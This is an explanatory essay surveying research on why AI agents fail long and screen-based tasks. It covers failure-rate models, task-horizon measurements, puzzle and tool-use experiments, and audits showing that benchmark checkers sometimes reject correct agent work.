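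This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. Under this formula, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured figure was a quarter of the horizon, or 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

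Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting themselves, although Ord noted that averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

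In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he changed his mind after fitting a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for whether the failure rate rises or falls. A constant rate corresponds to *k* = 1. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a *k* of 0.37. The failure rate thus seemed to fall as a task went on, so agents do better than the half-life formula predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

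The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs reliable work. The table applies the three curves to a model with a 27-hour horizon, using steepness values from older models (β = 1 and *k* = 0.6). Its figures are illustrations, not measurements of any current model.

| Curve | Task length at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 27 hours | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
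| METR's curve | 27 hours | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull | 27 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but not by enough to settle which is right. Ord concludes that the task lengths that agents can handle with 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

A falling curve has another possible explanation, which Ord mentioned in a footnote to the original paper. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of the tasks and 95% on the other half, and its failure rate stays constant within each task. The next table compares its average success with that of an agent that has the same failure rate on every task, chosen so that both agents have the same average success at 100 steps.

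| Steps in the task | Half easy, half hard | Same rate on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.4% | 92.4% |
| 100 | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 200 | 40.9% | 20.7% |
| 500 | 30.3% | 2.0% |

The mixture does worse on short tasks and much better on long ones, as in Ord's revised account. By step 100 the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, and the easy ones that remain have a low failure rate, so the overall failure rate falls even though the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works.

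Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this ambiguity is general. Any Weibull curve with a fitted *k* of 1 or less, and any METR curve with β of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, or even from tasks in which the failure rate rises. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because each task has only one length.

Running the same task several times helps show how much of the difficulty lies in the task itself, because the more that does, the more often the runs agree. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent, so differences between tasks clearly matter there too. Zhao also describes a concurrent analysis, by researchers who are still anonymous, that used repeated runs to correct for those differences and found that failure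 rates rise during a task. But that conclusion depends on the opening steps of a long task being as easy as the same steps in a short one, and in Zhao's own experiments, models did worse on those steps in the longer task.

Success on the desktop tasks also falls more slowly with task length than it would at a constant error rate, at least up to a point. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. At a constant error rate, it would have completed less than 6% of tasks at least twice as long, but it completed 16.7% of those that take 90 to 137 minutes. Opus 4.7 also completed 16.7% of these, when it would have completed less than 4% at a constant rate. The groups are small, though, and both models did much worse on still longer tasks.

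Splitting the work into short runs should raise the success rate if agents become less accurate as a run gets longer. It would help much less if certain tasks are hard for them regardless of length, and developers would then do better to find out what those tasks have in common.

### From software to screens

METR's tasks are largely software tasks, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all 27-hour office jobs. Ord pointed out that every task in the original set could be scored automatically, that none involved other agents, and that resource limits were loose. Automatic scoring matters because developers can train a model by rewarding answers that pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up in the same way.

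METR's November update also included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Software work probably also makes errors easier to repair. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, and the agent can read the error message and try again. It gets no such signal when it misreads a receipt or puts a logo half off the slide. An agent with the same raw accuracy in both settings could therefore have a much higher *r*, and so a much longer horizon, in software.

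Human time may also be a worse guide to difficulty for tasks done on screens. People find a button or notice overlapping text almost instantly, so these steps add little to the measured length of a task even when they stop an agent. Even within METR's own tasks, difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

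On OSWorld 2.0, the models' horizons were far shorter than 27 hours. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of even the shortest group of tasks, so their 50% horizon would be well under 45 minutes. Opus 5 completed 44.3% of tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours, which suggests a horizon of perhaps an hour. The 27-hour figure comes from different models, but at a doubling every 3.6 months, going from one hour to 27 would take about 17 months, much longer than the time between these results. The two tests also differ in how they estimate human time and how much an agent must get right to pass, so the ratio between their horizons means little.

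Models can have much shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks, even when the work doesn't involve a screen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from a general index of model capability, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. But the estimates would have to be wrong by more than a factor of 30 for the gap to disappear.

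## Experiments that supply the plan, the tools or the text

An agent that enters the wrong invoice total may have planned badly, seen the page unclearly or copied the number incorrectly, and the record of the run often fits all three explanations. An ablation narrows these down by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. A researcher could give the agent a written plan that specifies the corrected invoice and the October row. If the agent then failed less often, planning was at least part of the problem, but if it failed just as often, planning wasn't what held it back.

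Taking something away is less informative than supplying it. An agent that can't see the PDF will probably fail, which shows that the task requires vision but not that better vision would prevent the failures that happen when the agent can see the PDF.

### Adding numbers with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models both the knowledge and the plan for a task to test execution alone. The knowledge is a dictionary, provided at the start, that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan is a series of those words, given one per turn. The model looks up each word's number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the correct totals after those two words are 12 and −18.

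The first experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If every turn had been 99% accurate, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall to 50% from compounding alone. The models did worse because they became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues saw this by also scoring each turn separately, counting an addition as correct even if the total before it was wrong.

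The decline likely had two causes. The conversation was getting longer, and it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, so length alone hardly affected them. They did worse as the number of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning.

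Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason first kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct answers may make a model less likely to continue the pattern of earlier text. Their second explanation is that the reasoning from earlier turns is removed from the conversation, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, which gives the second explanation some support. Telling those models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

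Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. In another experiment, the model received a whole list of words at once, and the researchers searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried could manage more than six words. With it, the results in September 2025 were:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
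|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 additions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model at the time, made about one in every 540.

The experiment rules out missing knowledge and bad planning as the causes of these particular failures. It is weaker evidence about agents that work on a screen, which have many possible actions and can sometimes undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also report self-conditioning on three more realistic agent tests. But the agents in the desktop tests mostly ran with reasoning switched on, so the effect probably explains less of their failures than it would have a few years ago. Deleting the history also isn't an option for most of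 these agents. In the reimbursement claim, for example, the agent needed account codes it had read nearly 300 steps earlier.

### The dispute over puzzles

Sinha and colleagues were partly responding to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). In that paper, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

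The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers concluded that the models failed to develop general problem-solving abilities and might be running into fundamental barriers.

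Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month with three main objections:

- **Some puzzles had no solution.** In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river without any actor being left with someone else's agent. With a boat for three, it is impossible for six or more pairs, but the models still got a zero for failing to solve it.
- **Some answers were too long.** A 15-disk Hanoi solution has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that is roughly 328,000 tokens, five times the models' limit of 64,000.
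- **The models knew the method.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly accurate on 15 disks. Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure.

The first objection was clearly right. The second can't explain the main result, because by Lawsen's own estimate a list of moves for 12 disks would still fit within the limit, and most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen answered that models choose to stop early, as in one output where a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the list too long.

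In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but kept their conclusion. They noted that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, when the model had used little of its available space. Stopping early would have produced a short list of correct moves rather than an illegal move. They also supplied the method for a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and again it didn't help.

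The two sides' best results are consistent with each other. The models could write down the method for the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't follow it when they had to write out hundreds of moves themselves, whether they had recalled the method or read it in the prompt. So a missing plan didn't explain their failures. Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether accurately carrying out a known method counts as reasoning.

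### What the re-tests found

The 2025 thresholds apply to models that their makers have since replaced several times. The re-tests are more useful because they distinguish between explanations that the first exchange mixed together.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided the output limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the model had reached. Its success rate still fell at around eight disks, so the length of the answer couldn't have been the whole problem.

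They also repeated River Crossing using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, a task that can take 200 moves, but it struggled with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three. The small puzzles are harder because very few sequences of crossings work, so the difficulty there probably was in finding a plan. A long task with many possible solutions can be easier than a short one with few.

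*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split up the work further and solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. The system used a separate request for every move, discarded suspicious answers and took a vote among the rest. This shows that language models can be part of a reliable long process, although much of the reliability came from the software around the model.

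Voting works only if the errors are random. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives some evidence that errors in the Tower of Hanoi are random. In its experiment, the disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, and accuracy fell along the curve expected from small random errors adding up.

In other puzzles, the errors are systematic. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) supplied the solution method for Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of *n* checkers swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. It requested each move separately and measured the error rate. The rate was near zero for most moves, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half of the time on a few positions. Voting among repeated answers doesn't help there, because the model keeps giving the same wrong one.

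Their own method, LEAD, first asks for the next move several times. If the answers disagree, the model has to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and an earlier one, and the system combines the results. Looking ahead helps because a bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The table shows the share of puzzles solved:

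| Method | o4-mini, 195 moves | GPT-5.2, 255 moves | GPT-5.2, 288 moves | GPT-5.2, 323 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per request | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| One move per request, with voting | 0% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 76% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move puzzle almost every time but never solved the 255-move one. The cause was a position in the shorter puzzle that GPT-5.2 consistently got wrong, not the number of moves. The hard positions differed a great deal from model to model, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which positions are hard. Failures clustered in the same way in the OSWorld 2.0 scores, but here the researchers could find the exact moves responsible.

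*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more pessimistic reading. As the puzzles grew, models made illegal moves and referred to pieces that didn't exist. Longer reasoning didn't fix this, even with a large budget, which is good evidence that more thinking doesn't always help. But losing track of the pieces is a failure of execution, so it doesn't show that the models lacked a plan.

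Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested whether writing code helps models work out a hidden logical formula from data, one term at a time. At each step they gave the models all of the earlier terms, correctly filled in, so past mistakes couldn't affect the next answer. Accuracy still collapsed as the formula grew, except when the models could write and run code.

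The collapse probably happens because the model has to cancel out every earlier term before it can find the next one, so later steps need much more calculation. Self-conditioning can't explain it, since the history contained no errors. Despite the collapse, Koplow and colleagues cite reported AI solutions to previously unsolved problems as a sign that models have some ability to reason about new problems.

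An agent should leave exact bookkeeping to code wherever it can. It made sense for Apple's researchers to exclude tools, because they wanted to test the model's own reasoning, but a company that wants its expenses added up can use a spreadsheet. Code is less help in deciding which of four figures on a receipt is the right one.

### Supplying the right image tools

*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that problem. Its 680 questions are about images, many of them rotated, blurred or badly lit. The models can use 32 operations from OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, to rotate a picture, sharpen it, find edges or measure areas. Each question comes with a reference solution of about five operations on average.

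In the March 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, answering 44.4% of the questions without tools and 51.2% when it could write code to use them. GPT-5.2 went from 36.0% to 44.6%. Several open models did worse with tools than without.

Tools helped most on tasks that need only one simple operation. With tools, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 54% to 74% on reading text in damaged images but fell from 42.4% to 36.5% on counting objects. Counting overlapping objects requires a chain of operations with the right settings, and a wrong setting can produce a precise but incorrect number.

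Zhu and colleagues then varied how much help three models received. The models answered directly, used the tools with a one-sentence instruction, used them with detailed instructions, or used them with detailed instructions and the reference solution for each question. Scores rose slightly with each addition. In the main results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 46.5% when answering directly and 50.7% with ready-made tools and the detailed instructions. DeepEyes, a small open model trained to use image tools, rose from 26.5% to 29.3%. Adding the reference solutions gave Gemini 3 Flash limited further gains and DeepEyes a marginal one.

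In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the extra prompt contained a full reference trajectory for the question, so it already provided much of the plan. If the models still failed, they more likely had trouble choosing exact settings or seeing what the processed image showed. Zhu and colleagues instead conclude that the models can't work out how to combine the tools even when given the correct ones, which is a less natural reading of the experiment.

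There are other possibilities, though. The prompt allowed the model to refer to the reference solution but didn't require the model to follow it. The reference solutions may also be longer than necessary. Gemini 3 Flash averaged only 1.9 tool calls per question, compared with about five in the reference solutions, and still answered half of the questions correctly.

More tool calls certainly didn't mean better answers. Zhu and colleagues measured efficiency by tracing the final result back to the original picture and counting the calls along that path:

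Efficiency = calls that led to the final result / all calls

| Model | Calls per question | Efficiency | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 36.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.9 | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.2 | 16.8% | 40.7% |

This measure is a little harsh, because a crop that shows nothing useful can still help the model rule out part of the image. Still, only two of GPT-5.2's 13 calls were useful, so it seems to have been working largely by trial and error rather than carrying out a good plan badly.

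Zhu and colleagues also describe two typical mistakes. In one run, the model drew a circle and a line on the picture at positions estimated by eye, when it should first have used a tool to find the coordinates. In another, it used a tool's output without comparing it with the original image and missed the correct object. The second mistake resembles the unchecked hotel slide, except that here the model did not check a tool's result, rather than its own work.

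### Do better plans lead to better results?

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) separates planning from execution the other way round, by asking models for plans that are never carried out. It has 4,209 cases, some with images or video. In 1,109 of them, the model writes a complete plan with all its tool calls before acting. In another 900, it sees a partly finished run and chooses only the next one to three actions. A judge model decides whether the plan is sound and would satisfy the whole request.

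The 12 models did better when they planned one step at a time. GPT-5 wrote a correct complete plan in 74.5% of cases and chose a correct next step in 77.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 64.1% and 77.3%, and for GPT-4o they were 19.5% and 57.6%. The two tests used different cases, but Sun and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared the two methods on the same 300 samples.

The remaining cases make planning harder in three ways:

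- **Extra tools.** Sun and colleagues added between two and ten tools that looked relevant but weren't. GPT-5's rate of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 79.3% to 67.0%. Choosing the next step was much less affected, with GPT-5 losing 6.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than one.
- **Broken tools.** A tool that the agent needed returned an error, and a substitute was available. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the substitute about three-quarters of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 44.3% of cases and tried the broken tool again in 24.3%.
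- **Impossible tasks.** The right response was to refuse. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. When a task depended on an image that the model couldn't access, GPT-5 refused 89% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 16%.

The last result is worrying for multimodal work because in five out of six cases, Gemini 3 Pro planned as if it had evidence that it couldn't see. The extra-tools result suggests that developers could make an agent's plans worse by giving it every tool that might be useful.

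Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans lead to better results by running three models on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox and 200 from τ²-bench, two conversational tests of tool use. Each model did the tasks without a plan, with a plan it had written, and with a version of that plan it had revised after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. ToolSandbox scores how closely a run matches a reference, out of 100, while τ²-bench gives an average reward between 0 and 1.

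| Test | Model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% → 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% → 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% → 92.0% |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
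| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

Revising the plan improved the results in all six cases, so planning was part of the problem. But the plans improved far more than the results. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans that the judge considered correct almost doubled, while the model's average reward rose by only 0.07.

If we treat that reward as a success rate, the agent must have failed at least 14.5% of all tasks despite having a correct plan, since 83.5% of the plans were correct and only 69% of the tasks succeeded. It must also have completed at least 19% of all tasks with a first plan that the judge considered incorrect. The agent may have departed from those plans once it saw how the task was going, or the judge may have been too strict.

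The gains may also be larger than a user would get. The critic was a stronger model than the three it advised. It had instructions not to leak the answers, which suggests it had access to information an ordinary user wouldn't have. On ToolSandbox, its advice could have made a run closer to the reference without making it more useful. The revised plans also had an extra round of work, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the advice.

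In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues had open models revise plans without a critic. With a list of common planning errors to check against, InternVL3.5-241B raised its share of correct complete plans from 22% to 51%. When it reconsidered only the next step, its score fell from 79% to 72%. Extra reflection can lead a model to abandon a good decision, so telling an agent to think again before every click might make it perform worse overall.

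### Taking away the screenshots

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest experiment on how well an agent sees a screen, which neither ToolSandbox nor τ²-bench tests. The team used AI agents to build 934 browser tasks, each with its own working website, including pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. Another agent had to complete each task in a real browser before the team included the task in the test.

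Most models received both a screenshot and the DOM, which is the page's underlying structure, with its text, buttons and links. Yuan and colleagues then ran two of the models again with the DOM alone. The April 2026 results were:

| Tasks | Gemini 3 Pro, with and without screenshots | Gemini 3 Flash, with and without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86.4% / 80.1% | 82.4% / 78.7% |
| Medium | 82.1% / 61.8% | 73.5% / 50.9% |
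| Hard | 58.0% / 34.8% | 44.0% / 23.2% |
| All | 75.9% / 59.2% | 67.1% / 51.2% |

Both models lost about 16 points overall, and much more on the medium and hard tasks than on the easy ones. Gemini 3 Pro lost about three points on the tasks with the simplest visuals and 27 on those with the most complex. So the agents were using the screenshots, and the page's text couldn't replace them.

The experiment doesn't show that poor visual perception causes the remaining failures. Some tasks may have been impossible without screenshots because the answer was in a picture, and the agent that checked the tasks could view images. The agents also needed more rounds without screenshots. On hard tasks, the average number of rounds rose from 26.9 to 33.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 25.3 to 41.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, so some runs may have failed because they reached the test's limit on actions.

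Even with both the screenshot and the text, Gemini 3 Pro failed 42% of the hard tasks. Its score fell from 91.4% on the tasks with the simplest reasoning and calculation to 58.3% on those with the hardest. But WebForge tasks that are hard in one way tend to be hard in others too, so it is difficult to say how much each kind of difficulty contributes.

### Where the experiments disagree

The experiments agree most that models can fail even when they have the knowledge a task needs. They failed at sums they could do, at puzzles whose solution they could program and, in VTC-Bench, at questions that came with a reference solution. But most of these tasks needed little outside knowledge, so the experiments don't rule out missing knowledge as a cause of failure in tasks such as identifying a basketball arena or claiming a daily allowance.

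Experiments on planning have given conflicting results. Supplying the plan changed nothing for Shojaee and colleagues, but Sun and colleagues got better results with revised plans. A 2025 study by Shlomov and colleagues, which Yuan and colleagues cite in *WebForge*, instead gave web agents perfect grounding, so that they didn't have to find anything on the page themselves. The agents' planning was still only 86% accurate, and Shlomov and colleagues concluded that planning was the main bottleneck.

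Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a plan. In the Tower of Hanoi, the whole plan is available before the first move, and nothing later can change it. In the purchase-order task in OSWorld 2.0, the manager changed the rules while the agent was working, so no plan made at the start would have been enough. Supplying a plan tests whether the model can follow it, but not whether the model notices that the plan has to change, which is the kind of planning office work seems to need most.

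Findings also conflict on how much of its history an agent should see. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting earlier turns protected a model from its own mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé found that a model that sees only the current position can't recover from an error, and that GPT-5.2 did better on the longest puzzles when it could continue for several moves at a time. Both can be right, because a history contains mistakes that mislead the model and information it needs to correct them. That may be why OmniFocus, which replaced old images with notes and kept a list of requirements, helped on the workspace tasks.

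Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by about 17 points in WebForge when the screenshots were removed, and rose by about seven in VTC-Bench when image tools were added. Neither figure measures how many failures come from misreading images. AgentVista's failure labels address that question more directly, but they are a model's judgements rather than the results of an experiment.

The sizes of these effects can't simply be added up or ranked, even on the same test. If an agent finds the right plan for 60% of tasks and carries out a right plan correctly 60% of the time, it completes 36% of the tasks. Perfect planning or perfect execution alone would raise that to 60%, a gain of 24 points, while fixing both would gain 64 points. A small improvement from supplying the plan or the tools may therefore mean only that the agent still failed for another reason.

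A stronger test would give one agent the correct plan, the correct readings of every image, or both, on the same set of screen tasks. It would also need newer models, because the experiments on plans, tools and screenshots stop at models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The relative importance of each bottleneck may be different for the models that now lead the desktop tests.

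## Audits of how tests score agents

An experiment that supplies a plan or removes the screenshots still relies on a checker to decide which runs succeeded. If the checker rejects good work, or if the task is impossible, the run counts as a failure even though a better agent would have failed too. To find out how often this happens, someone has to replay the failed runs and judge them again.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for 150 public runs that five tests had recorded as failures. One of the tests was OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the short desktop test. WebArena and VisualWebArena use copies of websites such as shops and forums. WorkArena uses ServiceNow, a program for office administration, and AssistantBench consists of questions that require searching the open web.

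### Replaying 150 failures

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, read the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every run. They labelled each run as a genuine failure, correct work that the checker rejected, a broken task, or unclear. For genuine failures, they also gave the cause. The two models disagreed about the label or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 runs and another 30, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. Where the groups disagreed, a majority vote among people and models decided. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

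Twenty-three of the 150 recorded failures were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had completed the task in 16 of them (10.7% of the 150), and the task was broken in the other seven (4.7%).

| Test | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Share of failures that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
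| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena task, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker rejected the answer. In an AssistantBench task about places to eat, one search engine returned an error, and then another showed the agent a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

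The differences between tests are uncertain because the samples are small. A test with no errors in 24 runs could have a true error rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena, with five errors in 23 runs, could have a rate anywhere from 10% to 42%. The sample also had roughly equal numbers of runs from each web test, so the 15.3% applies to this mix and not to computer-use tests in general.

The judges' disagreements add uncertainty that the interval doesn't cover. The two models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the runs, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.71. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, kappa was 0.59 between the two human groups and ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 between each human group and each model. These runs were unusually hard to judge because they included every case on which the models disagreed. Still, one human group judged 20.2% of those failure verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%,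 compared with 7.7% for Claude Sonnet.

Judges also need to see the agent's screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. An audit that uses only text logs could miss many of a checker's mistakes.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar rate. Human reviewers checked GPT-5.5's failures on a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They changed a failure to a pass only if evidence beyond the agent's own claim of success, such as the state of the website or the screenshots, showed that the agent had done what the user asked.

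| Conditions | Passes recorded | Passes after review | Share of recorded failures that were correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 7.8% |
| 15 steps, with written guides | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 10.3% |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 11.5% |
| 25 steps, with written guides | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 10.5% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, is close to Dong and colleagues' overall 10.7%, but about half their figure for WebArena alone. Before the review, GPT-5.5 without the guides seemed to complete six fewer tasks with 25 steps than with 15, but the review reduced the difference to one task. Checker errors can therefore distort comparisons between two set-ups, even when the model and the tasks are the same.

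### What a correction does to the score

If a test records a success rate *S*, and a share *f* of its recorded failures are really correct work, the corrected rate is

S + f(1 − S)

The correction raises low scores the most because they have more failures to correct. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks on *OSWorld 2.0* and scored 83.5% on the corrected version of the earlier test. If 10.7% of the failures on each test were marked wrongly, the OSWorld 2.0 score would rise by about 8.5 points, to 29.1%, and the other by about 1.8 points, to 85.3%. The gap would shrink from 62.9 points to 56.2. Raising the OSWorld 2.0 score alone would close the original gap only if its checker were wrong about 79% of the failures.

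This is only an illustration, since Dong and colleagues didn't sample OSWorld 2.0, whose developers had checked its scoring for undeserved credit and rejected valid answers. The 10.7% is also uncertain, with an interval of 6.7% to 16.6%, which would add 5.3 to 13.2 points to the lower score.

The share of recorded failures that are wrong probably also rises as agents improve. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct work and an agent actually completes 30% of the tasks, only about 2% of its recorded failures are wrong. If the agent completes 90%, about 31% are wrong, because there are few genuine failures left. Most of the runs that Dong and colleagues reviewed came from a collection published in April 2025, so the rate they found could be too low for a current agent that scores near the top of an older test.

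When a task has many requirements, a wrong verdict on one of them often doesn't change the task's result, because the agent failed another. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of tool use, reviewers checked 180 verdicts on individual instructions, half of them passes and half failures. They upheld all 90 passes but decided that 11 of the 90 failures should have been passes. Correcting one of those would change the result of the whole task only if the agent had passed every other check. The 11 in 90 isn't an estimate of the overall error rate, because the sample deliberately included equal numbers of passes and failures. A random sample of 100 such checks had no errors.

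### Why the other runs failed

After the wrong and unclear verdicts, 122 genuine failures remained. Dong and colleagues assigned each one to the earliest mistake that made the run fail:

| Stage | Failures | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 (39.3%) | Repeating an action that had no effect (36), stopping too soon (8) |
| Planning | 43 (35.2%) | Repeating a plan without finding an alternative (20), violating the instructions (18) |
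| Execution and grounding | 17 (13.9%) | Choosing the wrong position or control (9), giving a tool invalid arguments (6) |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 (11.5%) | |

In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". It could evidently click the link, but it didn't react to what the screen showed.

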